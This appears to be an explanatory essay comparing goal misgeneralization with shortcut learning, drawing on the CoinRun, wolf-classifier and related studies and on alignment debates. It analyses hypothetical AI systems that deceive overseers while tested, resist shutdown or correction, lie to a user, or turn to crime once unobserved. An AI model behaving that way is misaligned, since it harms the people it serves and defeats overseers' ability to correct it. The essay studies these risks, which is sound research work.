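# Does the danger of competent wrong-goal pursuit justify a concept separate from shortcut learning?

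## Background: classifiers that learn shortcuts and agents that learn wrong goals

Developers train a machine learning system on one set of situations and use it in others. Any difference between the training situations and the later ones is a distribution shift, and any bad performance under such a shift is a robustness failure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example: a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals did surprisingly badly on X-rays from other hospitals.

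When an image classifier has a robustness failure, it may only mislabel a photograph. An agent, a system that takes a series of actions in an environment, may keep its skills in a new situation but use them to bring about something nobody asked for. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, treat this failure of agents as a separate problem called goal misgeneralization. Others regard it as shortcut learning, a failure long familiar in machine learning, with higher stakes. Two small experiments, one from 2016 and one from 2022, illustrate the difference between the classifier's failure and the agent's. Their systems are far less capable than current ones, but simple enough that we can see exactly what went wrong.

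### The wolf classifier

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built a bad classifier. They picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple statistical model to tell the two animals apart. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

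They tested whether people would notice by showing ten of the model's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The model mislabelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. Ten of the students trusted the model to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or the background as something it might be using. The researchers then showed the same pictures again with an explanation of which parts of each image had driven the prediction. Now only three students trusted the model and 25 mentioned the snow. The experiment shows how easily such a classifier can pass for a working system, even among people with some training, but it had too few subjects and too rigged a training set to show how common such classifiers are.

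Relying on snow is what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut, a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. They define shortcuts by narrowing down the rules a system could use to sort its inputs. Only some of these rules sort the training examples correctly, and fewer still also work on new examples from the same source. Among the rules that do both, shortcuts fail when the data change in some systematic way, while the intended solution keeps working.

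Their own demonstration uses a small neural network trained on pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location alone. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the feature that people cared about. The pneumonia classifier had gone wrong in much the same way. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

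Image networks that learn shortcuts still generalise, but in ways people wouldn't. For example, they will label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty. Geirhos and colleagues describe such cases as a failure "to generalise in the intended direction". Their description, published two years before the term "goal misgeneralization" appeared in a paper's title, already separates a system that learned the wrong thing from one that learned nothing.

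Why does training settle on the wrong rule? Part of the answer is underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define as follows. A training procedure chooses a predictor f from a set F of possible ones by making its expected error on the training distribution P as small as it can. They write this error as

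R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is the input, Y the right answer and ℓ the penalty for a wrong one. The procedure is underspecified when many members of F reach almost the same low error. No test on data from P can separate these predictors, yet on other data they may behave very differently, and the procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. It is like having fewer equations than unknowns: many solutions satisfy all the equations, and the equations give no reason to prefer one.

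Which shortcut a model learns can depend on something as trivial as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. D'Amour and colleagues tested systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. In each area, they found models that had equally good test scores but performed differently from one another on harder tests. Some pairs of models that differed only in their seed had learned different shortcuts.

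Some shortcuts arise differently. One classifier for skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The ink may carry information that the image of the skin lacks, in which case the best possible predictor on those data has to use it, and every training run should end with the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, where the intended rule would have scored just as well. The wolf photographs are a case of underspecification, since "wolf" and "snow" both sort all 20 correctly.

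### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a simple platform video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. But in every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

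The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies, cleared obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it usually ignored the coin. It sometimes picked the coin up, slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests that it mostly hit the coin by accident. The problem largely went away when the coin's position varied across training levels.

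Several goals could explain the agent's behaviour, most obviously "go to the end of the level", but also "go to the wall" or "go right". To distinguish between the last two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so "go right" fits better.

"Go right" is a proxy goal because it matched the intended goal throughout training but not later. Proxy goals can also involve collecting objects. In another of the team's games, the agent collected keys in a maze and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that concentrated on finding keys did well. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless.

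Shah and colleagues use "goal" in a weak sense. The system's behaviour in the new situation only has to amount to doing some other task well. They state explicitly that the system need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue one.

Competent pursuit of a wrong goal is usually contrasted with capability failure, in which a system loses its abilities in a new situation and gets stuck, acts at random or breaks down. Shah and colleagues caused such a failure in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent from then on.

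The CoinRun agent also differs from a system whose designers rewarded the wrong thing, a problem called misspecification. In a well-known example, a program that was supposed to learn Tetris learned to pause the game so that it never lost. A system that exploits a faulty reward does well by that reward, whereas the CoinRun agent, once the coin had moved, did badly by the reward that had trained it. Its reward was correct, but training never separated the coin from the end of the level. Geirhos and colleagues list the Tetris program among their shortcuts, so the older term was never confined to classifiers.

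### From pseudo-alignment to goal misgeneralization

Researchers described the idea before the CoinRun experiment and have renamed it twice. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described mesa-optimizers, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. They called such a model pseudo-aligned if its objective matches the intended one on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and that may later head for red objects and pass by a blue door. In the same year, Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, distinguished an agent that breaks in a new situation from one that competently achieves something else, and thought the competent one more dangerous in general. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment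 Terminology*, then named the two properties involved "capability robustness" and "objective robustness", and an early version of the CoinRun paper reported "objective robustness failures". Rohin Shah proposed the term "goal misgeneralization", which Langosco and colleagues adopted to avoid confusion with misspecified rewards.

The older term, pseudo-alignment, referred to models that internally run a search guided by an explicit objective. Goal misgeneralization describes behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The newer term therefore covers many more systems.

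The term "goal misgeneralisation" is now in official use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it alongside goal misspecification as a way in which a model can come to conflict with its developers' intentions, and still illustrates it with the agent and the coin. Research has moved on to the wider question of which goals a given course of training will produce. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to seek one coloured shape, or first one and then another, in more than 100 different training sequences. They then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 new environments. The agents chose consistently enough that a ranking of objects based on some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Goals from the first stage of training also had some influence after the second.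 These results come from toy mazes, which Brown and Young chose so that they could vary the training systematically.

### What a separate name could mark

A name for a failure can mark a distinct cause, form of behaviour or level of danger. Medicine has names of all three kinds. "Tuberculosis" refers to an infection with particular bacteria. "Seizure" refers to an event that doctors recognise by its form and that has many causes. "Notifiable disease" refers to illnesses that doctors must report because they threaten the public, though they have little in common biologically.

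If "goal misgeneralization" refers to a cause, wrong goals must arise in some way that shortcuts do not. Langosco and colleagues say that the failure has distinct causes, but they also say that CoinRun is underspecified. Its training levels fit "get the coin" and "go right" equally well, much as the 20 photographs fit "wolf" and "snow".

If "goal misgeneralization" names a form of behaviour, it refers to skills that survive the shift and serve a consistent but unintended end. This clearly separates the CoinRun agent from the one stuck near the top of its map. It is harder to say whether it separates the CoinRun agent from the wolf classifier, because the classifier also went on detecting snow quite reliably. Shah and colleagues include the classifier in a list of examples of goal misgeneralization, with "detect snow" as the goal.

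Most writing on the subject stresses the danger. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent which capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states", while an incapable one risks only accidents. In their conference slides, they present this as a threat model, an account of what could cause harm and how, and describe a "non-random failure, targeted at achieving a goal". The argument concerns the same pattern in far more capable systems that can affect the real world, since the game agent itself could not hurt anyone.

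The difference in danger is enough to justify giving competent wrong-goal pursuit separate emphasis. Researchers could keep speaking of shortcuts and robustness failures, and add that the cases in which a capable system keeps its skills deserve most of the attention, testing and money. A separate concept may need more, such as its own cause or a form of behaviour that observers can reliably recognise. If competent pursuit of a wrong goal had the same cause as shortcut learning, and no sharp line divided the two in behaviour, would the danger alone justify a separate concept?

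## The case that wrong goals need a concept of their own

The distinction between breaking down and competently doing the wrong thing grew out of the worry that a powerful system could do irreversible damage in a single failure. Good average performance isn't enough to make such a system safe, but nobody can promise that it will never make a mistake. In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), divided failures into "benign" and "malign" ones and suggested the more modest aim of ruling out the malign ones.

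### Benign and malign failures

In a benign failure, a system performs badly because it can't handle a new situation. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit the weakness like a security hole in ordinary software. Benign failures can still be disastrous. Christiano compared them to human incompetence, which could threaten humanity's survival if the incompetent person were in charge of something dangerous enough. But the system's errors don't systematically push the world away from what people value.

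In a malign failure, the system still behaves competently but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. Christiano thought this could threaten humanity's survival even without some other dangerous technology or situation. He also thought malign failures were less likely than benign ones and might be avoidable even in the worst case.

Christiano also had a reason for separating malign from benign failures that doesn't depend on the stakes. Training makes a model intelligent only by improving what it does on the training data, so a part of the model that never does anything on that data can't have become intelligent. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it must use machinery that already runs during training. Researchers who can read a model's internal computations might find that machinery before anything goes wrong. A benign failure, by contrast, may come from a part of the model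 that training hardly touched. If this is right, malign failures are easier to look for than benign ones, as well as more harmful. Christiano warned that the reasoning was subtle and easy to get wrong.

Christiano also admitted that the line isn't always sharp. A system might predict what a person wants, then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, the search will favour strategies that exploit the error. The original mistake is incompetence at prediction, but the result is a capable system working against the person it serves. He hoped the line would be sharper for systems built to accept correction rather than to find the best possible action.

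His later essay *My research methodology* addresses a narrower class of failures. It calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Its goal is to find training methods for which nobody could tell a plausible story about how they produce such an AI, whatever the facts about neural networks turn out to be. There would be no hope of meeting that standard for mistakes in general, but meeting it is at least conceivable for a small class of failures, which gives researchers a reason to define that class separately.

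### Two axes instead of one

Mikulik's note *2-D Robustness* proposes plotting Christiano's pair on two axes, one for how well a system's capabilities hold up outside its training situations and one for how well its alignment does. Researchers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, the drop in performance on the intended objective when a system leaves those situations. By that measure, an agent that gets stuck and an agent that runs past the coin may look equally bad.

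The second axis changes the practical advice. More robustness is always better on a single scale, but with two axes, a developer who makes a system's skills more robust but not its goal may make the system more dangerous. Mikulik suggests that for some systems, we might prefer total confusion in a new situation to continued competence in pursuit of the wrong objective. For example, a sufficiently capable agent might hinder attempts to shut it down, provided that its skills carry over to situations where people make such attempts.

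Mikulik concedes that the single scale has one clear advantage, which is that researchers can measure it. They had no obvious way to measure the two axes. In a comment on the note, William_S suggested a way to measure capability. Researchers would infer what reward the system seems to pursue from its behaviour in the new situation, train a fresh system to do equally well on that reward, and count the training steps this takes. The method assumes that researchers can infer the reward.

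Langosco and colleagues go further and call goal misgeneralization "a natural category" because it has distinct causes and poses distinct problems. They compare it to adversarial failures, in which someone alters an input to fool a model. Adversarial failures are robustness failures too, but they have long had their own name and research literature.

The causes Langosco and colleagues describe are only partly distinct from those of shortcut learning. One condition is that a proxy exists, and snow is a proxy just as the end of a level is. Another is that training is varied enough to produce skills that work elsewhere, since otherwise the agent fails because it lacks the ability to succeed. This second condition wasn't necessary for the wolf classifier's mistake. Langosco and colleagues also expect agents to learn proxies that are achieved more often than the real goal. Their agent may have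 learned to collect keys partly because it came across keys more often than it could open chests. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

They also have a reason for limiting their definition to reinforcement learning. They concede that when a classifier makes an error, it is hard to say whether it lacks ability or has the wrong goal. With an agent, ability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment responds to actions, and the goal to understanding what earns reward. The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task defines the environment's responses and the rewards separately, whereas a classifier's task consists only of inputs and right answers.

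### The argument from stakes

The reasons these researchers give for worrying more about wrong goals than about breakdowns can be put together as one argument with five premises:

1. A system's skills can survive a change of situation in which its pursuit of the intended goal does not.
2. Skills give a system access to harmful outcomes that random behaviour would almost never reach.
3. Most goals give a capable system a reason to avoid correction.
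4. Good behaviour in testing hides a wrong goal.
5. Greater capability cures incompetence but makes the pursuit of a wrong goal more harmful.

If all five are true, then some robustness failures are more damaging, harder to correct and harder to notice than others, and are likely to get worse as AI improves. On this view, researchers who group them with every other kind of bad performance will overlook the failures that matter most.

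The game agents show that skills can survive while the intended goal is lost, but not how often this happens. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their own examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of its frequency. Some researchers expect skills to carry over further than goals as a general rule. Others answer that a language model needs billions of words to acquire its abilities but only thousands of human judgements to direct them at a task, which suggests that directing them may be the easier part. However, a direction that takes little data to set may still fail to hold when the situation changes, which is the concern here.

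The premise about access to harmful outcomes is mostly conceptual. Suppose a harmful result takes 20 steps, each with four options, only one of which leads towards the result. A system acting at random would get there about once in a trillion attempts, while a system that can plan might get there whenever its goal required it. But some harms take only one wrong move, as when a car swerves into oncoming traffic, and in those cases a broken system can be just as deadly as a skilled one. It is an empirical question how much of the harm worth fearing takes many steps.

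Most goals would give a system a reason to avoid correction, because a system that people have switched off or retrained can no longer pursue its old goal. *Truth and Advantage*, an essay on deceptive AI, similarly argues that an AI could often achieve more by deceiving its operators, and that this is a fact about the world, not about the AI. Developers could try to make it false, to keep the AI from noticing it, or to keep the AI from taking advantage of it. According to the essay, the first is as hard as the whole alignment problem, and the other two conflict with intelligence itself, which consists largely of working out truths and advantages from faint hints.

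This reasoning is conceptual, and it applies only to systems that plan ahead, understand something about the people overseeing them, and have a goal that correction would interfere with. The CoinRun levels contained nothing like an off switch, so the goal "go right" gave that agent no reason to avoid one. Narrow tools such as chip-design programs or physics simulators may never meet these conditions either. Experiments are needed to find out whether current general-purpose models do.

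The premise about testing is partly true by definition, as it is for any underspecified problem. Good results are also better evidence of ability than of the intended goal, because a system can perform well without that goal but can hardly do so without the skill. Whether real tests leave out the situations that would reveal a wrong goal is an empirical question. In CoinRun, moving the coin was enough to reveal one.

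*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* raises the possibility that trainers might not recognise a well-aligned system if they had one. Such a system probably wouldn't tell its graders everything they most wanted to hear, so grading may select for something else from the start. That would be a serious but different problem, at least partly one of misspecification, because the feedback itself would be wrong.

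Both parts of the last premise, about greater capability, are empirical claims. Shah and colleagues note that larger models and more training data often improve robustness, but they leave the effect of scale on goal misgeneralization to future work. More capability could also help a system work out what people meant, and both kinds of failure might then decrease. If the premise holds, researchers have a good reason to sort failures early, because ordinary progress will fix some and worsen others.

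Only some of the five premises set goal misgeneralization apart from shortcut learning. The wolf classifier also kept its skill, and many of the people who inspected it missed the flaw. But it had no way to string actions together towards a distant result, and no reason to avoid correction. The case therefore rests mostly on the premises about access to harmful outcomes and about correction, which concern capable agents. These premises support a narrower concept than the one Shah and colleagues define, which also includes the wolf classifier.

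### Three hypothetical systems

Shah and colleagues argue that a system that competently pursues a wrong goal can do significantly more harm than one that fails randomly, because coherent behaviour can have more impact. They describe three hypothetical systems to show how this could become catastrophic.

The first is a deceptive model. The comparison is between two very knowledgeable systems trained for the same task. One performs the task as its designers intended. The other pursues something else but knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly, so it acts well for now. The two behave identically throughout training, so even a perfect scoring method can't determine which one the developers get.

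The CoinRun agent matched the intended behaviour through an accident of level design, and anyone could break the match by moving the coin. The deceptive model, by contrast, matches the intended behaviour deliberately, and could do so in any test it recognised as a test. The example shows that such a model is compatible with correct feedback, but gives no reason to think that training would be likely to produce one.

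A more ordinary system arranges Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic she usually met her friends in restaurants, so the goals "book restaurants" and "book what Alice prefers" led to the same bookings. Once the pandemic starts, she asks for a video call. In the imagined dialogue, the scheduler urges her to go to a restaurant anyway and tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

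The scheduler is a useful companion to the deceptive model because it has no plan to gain power and no fear of shutdown. It manipulates Alice because it has a mundane goal and is good at persuasion, not because it is ignorant. Shah and colleagues stipulate that it may know perfectly well what she would prefer. But the example depends on an assumption that is in dispute. The scheduler would argue and lie only if "book restaurants" worked as a goal, so that it used its other skills when something got in the way. If it had merely learned a habit of booking restaurants, it would book the wrong table and stop there.

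Shah and colleagues draw a wider lesson from the pandemic. Some conditions always happen to stay constant during training, such as cheap clean water or the absence of a world war. If one of these changed, a few AI systems might fail, which could change conditions for other systems and make them fail too. This danger is real, but it isn't specific to wrong goals, because systems that simply broke down could start the same cascade.

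The third system, a superhuman hacker, begins as a programming assistant that learns from human judgements of its code. The intended goal was to write the software people asked for, but it has learned to get them to click the button that accepts its work. For a long time, writing useful code is the best way to get clicks, so nobody can tell the two goals apart. As the system learns more about the world and its own position in it, it discovers that crime and bribery would bring more clicks, and turns to them once it is confident that its overseers won't notice.

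The distribution shift here comes from the system's own growing ability, rather than from an outside change such as a moved coin or a pandemic. As developers succeed in making the system more capable, it gains options it never had in training, and pursuing the proxy goal no longer means pursuing the intended one. Shah and colleagues call the story "quite implausible" as written, and say only that they know of no concrete technical reason that rules such a catastrophe out. That is enough to justify studying the possibility, but not to say how probable it is.

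### Narrower classes, greater worry

Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 work on mesa-optimizers, argued for separate names in an online exchange in 2020. Someone had asked what pseudo-alignment added to the familiar fact that machine learning can fail outside its training situations. Hubinger agreed that pseudo-alignment was a robustness problem, and thought the analysis of it mattered more than whether it counted as a new one.

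Hubinger pictured three nested classes. The widest contains all robustness problems. The second contains the cases in which a system keeps its capabilities but not its intended objective. The third contains only the pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizers among those cases. He said he divided robustness problems this way because each narrower class is more concerning for safety than the one around it.

"More concerning" has to mean more concerning per case, because a narrower class can't be more probable than the wider class that contains it, or account for more total expected harm. Hubinger's ordering is therefore compatible with mesa-optimizers being rare. It supports giving them special attention if each case would be bad enough to offset their rarity, or if studying them separately leads to better ways of preventing them.

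Another participant defended the distinction, arguing that the possibility of a competent system with the wrong objective was known, but few researchers were paying attention to it, and those who said they worked on "robustness" weren't separating it from loss of capability. The participant granted that the line between the two was blurry. Langosco and colleagues likewise write that earlier work on generalisation had "largely failed to distinguish" the two failures. That is a little unfair to the 2020 survey of shortcut learning, which drew a similar line, though it sorted failures by the kind of rule a model had learned and not by what a capable agent might do with it.

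## The case that one phenomenon has two names

Hubinger described his nested classes in reply to a July 2020 question from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models. Nostalgebraist had just read the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers and couldn't see what it added to what people in machine learning (ML) already knew. The question, posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, was "Why is pseudo-alignment 'worse' than other ways ML can fail to generalize?"

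Deception was the exception. A model that behaves well in training only because it is waiting for a better opportunity would fail quite differently from ordinary systems, though nostalgebraist thought producing one would take similarly exotic conditions. The paper's other cases looked like the ordinary problem under a new name.

### Red doors and blue doors

In the paper's maze example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. While every door is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same rewards. The rewards differ once the doors are blue and some red objects aren't doors. If the agent then heads for the red objects, the paper describes this as its capabilities generalising without its objective, because it still navigates the maze but goes to the wrong object.

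Nostalgebraist replaced the agent with a "dumb classifier with no internal search". Suppose the classifier learns from labelled pictures in which all the doors are red and nothing else is. The rule "red means door" fits every picture, but a classifier that learns it will label a blue door "not a door" and a red chair "door". Both answers are wrong, though the classifier still detects colour as well as it ever did and applies its rule correctly. Its capabilities have generalised but its objective has not. That description was meant to identify a special danger, but it also fits one of the most ordinary mistakes in machine learning. Nostalgebraist agreed that this kind of problem was bad, but didn't see what was new about it.

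Image networks can often be divided into a skill and a target, which weakens the objection that only the maze agent can be. We can imagine changing the agent's destination while leaving its navigation alone, whereas the classifier seems only to apply the rule "red". But engineers routinely adapt a trained network to a new task by retraining only its last layer and keeping the earlier ones, which detect edges, textures and shapes. The earlier layers correspond to the agent's navigation and the last layer to its destination. A network that calls red chairs doors could therefore be a skilled system with the wrong target, like the agent.

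Nostalgebraist also questioned the paper's claim that the safety properties of a training process may not carry over to a mesa-optimizer it produces. Nostalgebraist asked what such a property could be, other than a fact about the models the process tends to produce, and argued that if a safety guarantee holds for every model except mesa-optimizers, the exception should appear in the mathematics, whether or not anyone has thought of mesa-optimizers. Nostalgebraist allowed that people sometimes overlook a whole class of cases. Early notions of continuity, for instance, tacitly left out functions like Weierstrass's, which is continuous everywhere but has no slope at any point. But to be convinced, nostalgebraist wanted a real example of a safety guarantee with such a gap. Hubinger answered that a guarantee about the best possible model needn't hold for the models that training actually finds,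 which is true but applies equally to classifiers.

### What the definition of goal misgeneralization lets in

Two years later, Shah and colleagues conceded much of this in an appendix. They wrote that spurious correlations, in which a feature happens to accompany the right answer in the training data, "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization" when they mislead an image classifier. Besides the wolf classifier, they list a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. They give its intended goal as "detect tumors" and its misgeneralized goal as "detect rulers". They also list a system meant to identify criminals by their faces, from a controversial study whose approach they do not endorse. It may have learned to detect smiles, because the people in the non-criminal photographs tended to be smiling.

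The list also includes the X-ray classifier, with "detect hospital" as its misgeneralized goal. Geirhos and colleagues had used the same classifier as an example of shortcut learning. The same mistake by the same system therefore appears in the literature under both names.

Besides a consistent wrong rule, Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They provisionally count a model as capable if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Otherwise, they call the failure one of capability. They describe the surviving capability of all four classifiers as "image feature detection". This is generous, because a network that can detect rulers can't necessarily learn to detect tumours after a little tuning. If it can't, it belongs with the capability failures, and the concession is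 smaller than it looks. But the answer could easily differ between classifiers. The definition would then divide the cases of shortcut learning, grouping some classifiers with the CoinRun agent.

At the other extreme, the definition covers a system with no neural network at all. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It gives each flight a score,

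score = (a × cost) + (b × number of stops) + (c × night),

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 for a day flight, and books the flight with the highest score. Alice dislikes all three features, and her true weights are a = −1, b = −5 and c = −3. The assistant has seen her choose twice. Once she took a nonstop night flight at a cost of 7 over two flights with a stop, one at night for 4 and one by day for 8. The other time she paid 8 for a nonstop night flight when she could have had a stop at night for 5 or by day for 7.

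Her weights explain both choices, but so do a = 1, b = −5 and c = 2, because the penalty for stops is large enough to determine every comparison in those choices. An assistant with the second set of weights acts as if Alice liked expensive night flights. When both flights are nonstop, it will prefer a night flight at 7 to a day flight at 4. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization. It is also underspecification in nearly its simplest form, since there are too few choices to determine the three weights in a sum.

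One experiment by Shah and colleagues can be described equally well as goal misgeneralization or as shortcut learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about arithmetic expressions such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, the computer asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then gave the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when an expression had none, as in 6 + 2, it asked the user what 6 was before answering, although its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known. Shah and colleagues describe its misgeneralized goal as querying the user at least once before answering. One could equally say that Gopher picked up a pattern shared by all ten dialogues, which is the usual description of a shortcut and predicts the same unnecessary question.

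The newer term also doesn't help anyone predict which rule a system will learn. Shah and colleagues write that their framework establishes only that a system could learn either the intended goal or the wrong one. To predict which is more likely, researchers need to understand the biases of the training process, just as they would to predict whether a classifier will identify an animal by its shape or by the snow behind it.

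Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from other robustness failures by the coherence of the system's behavior. This criterion excludes systems that act at random, but not the ruler detector, which is consistently wrong. If the ruler detector counts as coherent, then coherence can't separate a dangerous agent from a faulty classifier, and only the difference in harm can.

### A divide or a spectrum

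Rohin Shah, who proposed the name "goal misgeneralization" and co-led the 2022 paper, preferred to separate capability robustness from objective robustness less than Hubinger's definitions did. He explained in the Alignment Newsletter in November 2020 that he expected performance to rise smoothly as models got more computing power, data and capacity, and didn't expect a clear divide between the two kinds of robustness.

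His expectation drew on a paper about scaling laws covered in the same issue. In that paper, models of many sizes learned to predict images, videos and the answers to mathematical problems, and their error fell along a smooth curve as computing power grew. Shah was struck that this held even for mathematics, which seems to require reasoning. He suggested that "reasoning" may be only a name for a certain level of capability on a continuous scale. He added that the models hadn't yet reached that level and that the trend might break there, though he wouldn't bet on it. If he was right about reasoning, a model that pursues the intended goal in a new situation might likewise just be one that performs better there.

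This argument has a gap, because the curves record average error. A model's average error could fall smoothly while its remaining mistakes changed from scattered to consistent, and the curve would not show the change. Shah helped define goal misgeneralization two years later, so he evidently didn't think a blurred line made the category useless.

Hubinger's definitions also have a logical problem. *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* calls an agent capability-robust if it keeps performing well on its "behavioral objective", the objective that a perfect observer would infer from its behaviour. If the observer assumes that the agent never makes mistakes, the observer must conclude that the agent stuck near the top of its map had the objective of staying there, and succeeded. No agent could then have a capability failure.

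If we instead measure ability by the intended objective, every capability failure also becomes an objective failure, because an agent that fumbles the intended task doesn't behave as if it were pursuing that task. Either way, the distinction between the two kinds of failure disappears. An observer could preserve it by correcting for the agent's mistakes, but would first need to know which parts of its behaviour were mistakes and which were strange preferences. Formal tests of goal-directedness are meant to avoid this problem.

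The CoinRun researchers acknowledged all this in a 2021 discussion of terminology. They concluded that robustness failures lie on a spectrum, from cases where a system loses its capabilities to cases where it loses only its objective, and that the two ends differ enough to make the spectrum meaningful. Someone who thinks there is only one phenomenon can accept that, because the ends of a scale can have useful names, as "hot" and "cold" do, without needing separate theories.

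Since the line is so hard to draw, researchers might try to do without it. Rohin Shah suggested dividing alignment work into two tasks that are defined without mentioning goals. One is to get strong performance in normal situations, and the other is to get acceptable behaviour in all situations. The second task covers an agent that has learned the wrong goal, an agent that follows habits that no longer suit its surroundings, and an agent that stops acting competently, provided that what they do is unacceptable.

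### Misalignment as misgeneralization

A research programme now rests on a similar idea. Plaut (2026), in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that many safety failures, from medical errors and car crashes to rogue AI, come from incorrect behaviour under distribution shift. In his simplified version of the argument, a system hopefully did nothing bad in training, since otherwise nobody should have released it. If it does something bad afterwards, the likely reason is a difference between training and use.

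Misalignment seems the hardest failure to fit into this scheme, since people usually define it by a system's goals. Plaut describes an AI whose designers want it to make as many paperclips as possible within legal and ethical limits, but which learns only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it never has a chance to break the law, it will act just as its designers wanted. It may also act that way on purpose while people are supervising it. Anyone who still calls it misaligned has to appeal to its true internal goal, which nobody can observe directly and which may not be a coherent notion.

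Plaut proposes to start from behaviour instead. An agent that acts aligned in a situation is aligned in that situation, and researchers should ask whether its good behaviour will carry over to others. The move from supervised to unsupervised work is then a distribution shift like any other, and it is the shift that triggers bad behaviour in a deceptive agent. On this view, a wrong goal matters only because it predicts bad behaviour later. Plaut favours this approach because researchers can test it directly and because it leads them to concrete questions.

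The approach also explains why a better reward wouldn't solve the problem. Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface that held only mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase in the way. The robot's training is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so the robot can't tell which it is. Plaut concludes that an agent should notice when a situation is unfamiliar and then ask for help or do something safe, although his team found that sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did poorly on the CoinRun problem. The same advice applies to a chatbot, a surgical robot and an autonomous weapon, whether or not the agent has anything we should call a goal.

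However, Plaut still relies partly on the idea of goals. He separates an agent that tries to be safe but fails from one that never tries, and offers his approach as a complement to the older one. The distinction matters for his own proposal because, he concedes, a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends the method as part of training, not as a way to catch such an agent later. So even someone who cares only about behaviour may need to know an agent's goal to predict whether it will ask for help.

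Nostalgebraist left out deception as a special case, whereas Plaut includes it by counting the absence of a supervisor as a change in the environment. That makes the single category more complete but also very broad. Participants in other discussions of distribution shift worried that, if the term is loose enough, any catastrophe after training involves a shift by definition, because there was no catastrophe in training. The category would then no longer explain anything.

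Plaut avoids the worst of this by listing failures that his approach doesn't cover. Some were already present in training, but developers left them unfixed or missed them because they were rare. Others arise when agents that are safe individually interact. One reply to nostalgebraist went further and predicted that models with almost the right objective would also do very bad things in their training situations, without anyone detecting it. If that happens, some competent pursuit of wrong goals isn't a failure to generalise. It would fall outside both shortcut learning and Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires good behaviour in training.

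### More attention without a new category

Two failures of the same kind can deserve very different amounts of money and attention. Rust on a garden gate and rust on a suspension bridge are the same chemical process, and engineers use the same word for both, even though they inspect the bridge far more often. In a reply to nostalgebraist, Abram Demski mentioned "impactful generalization failures" as the plain description one might expect people to use.

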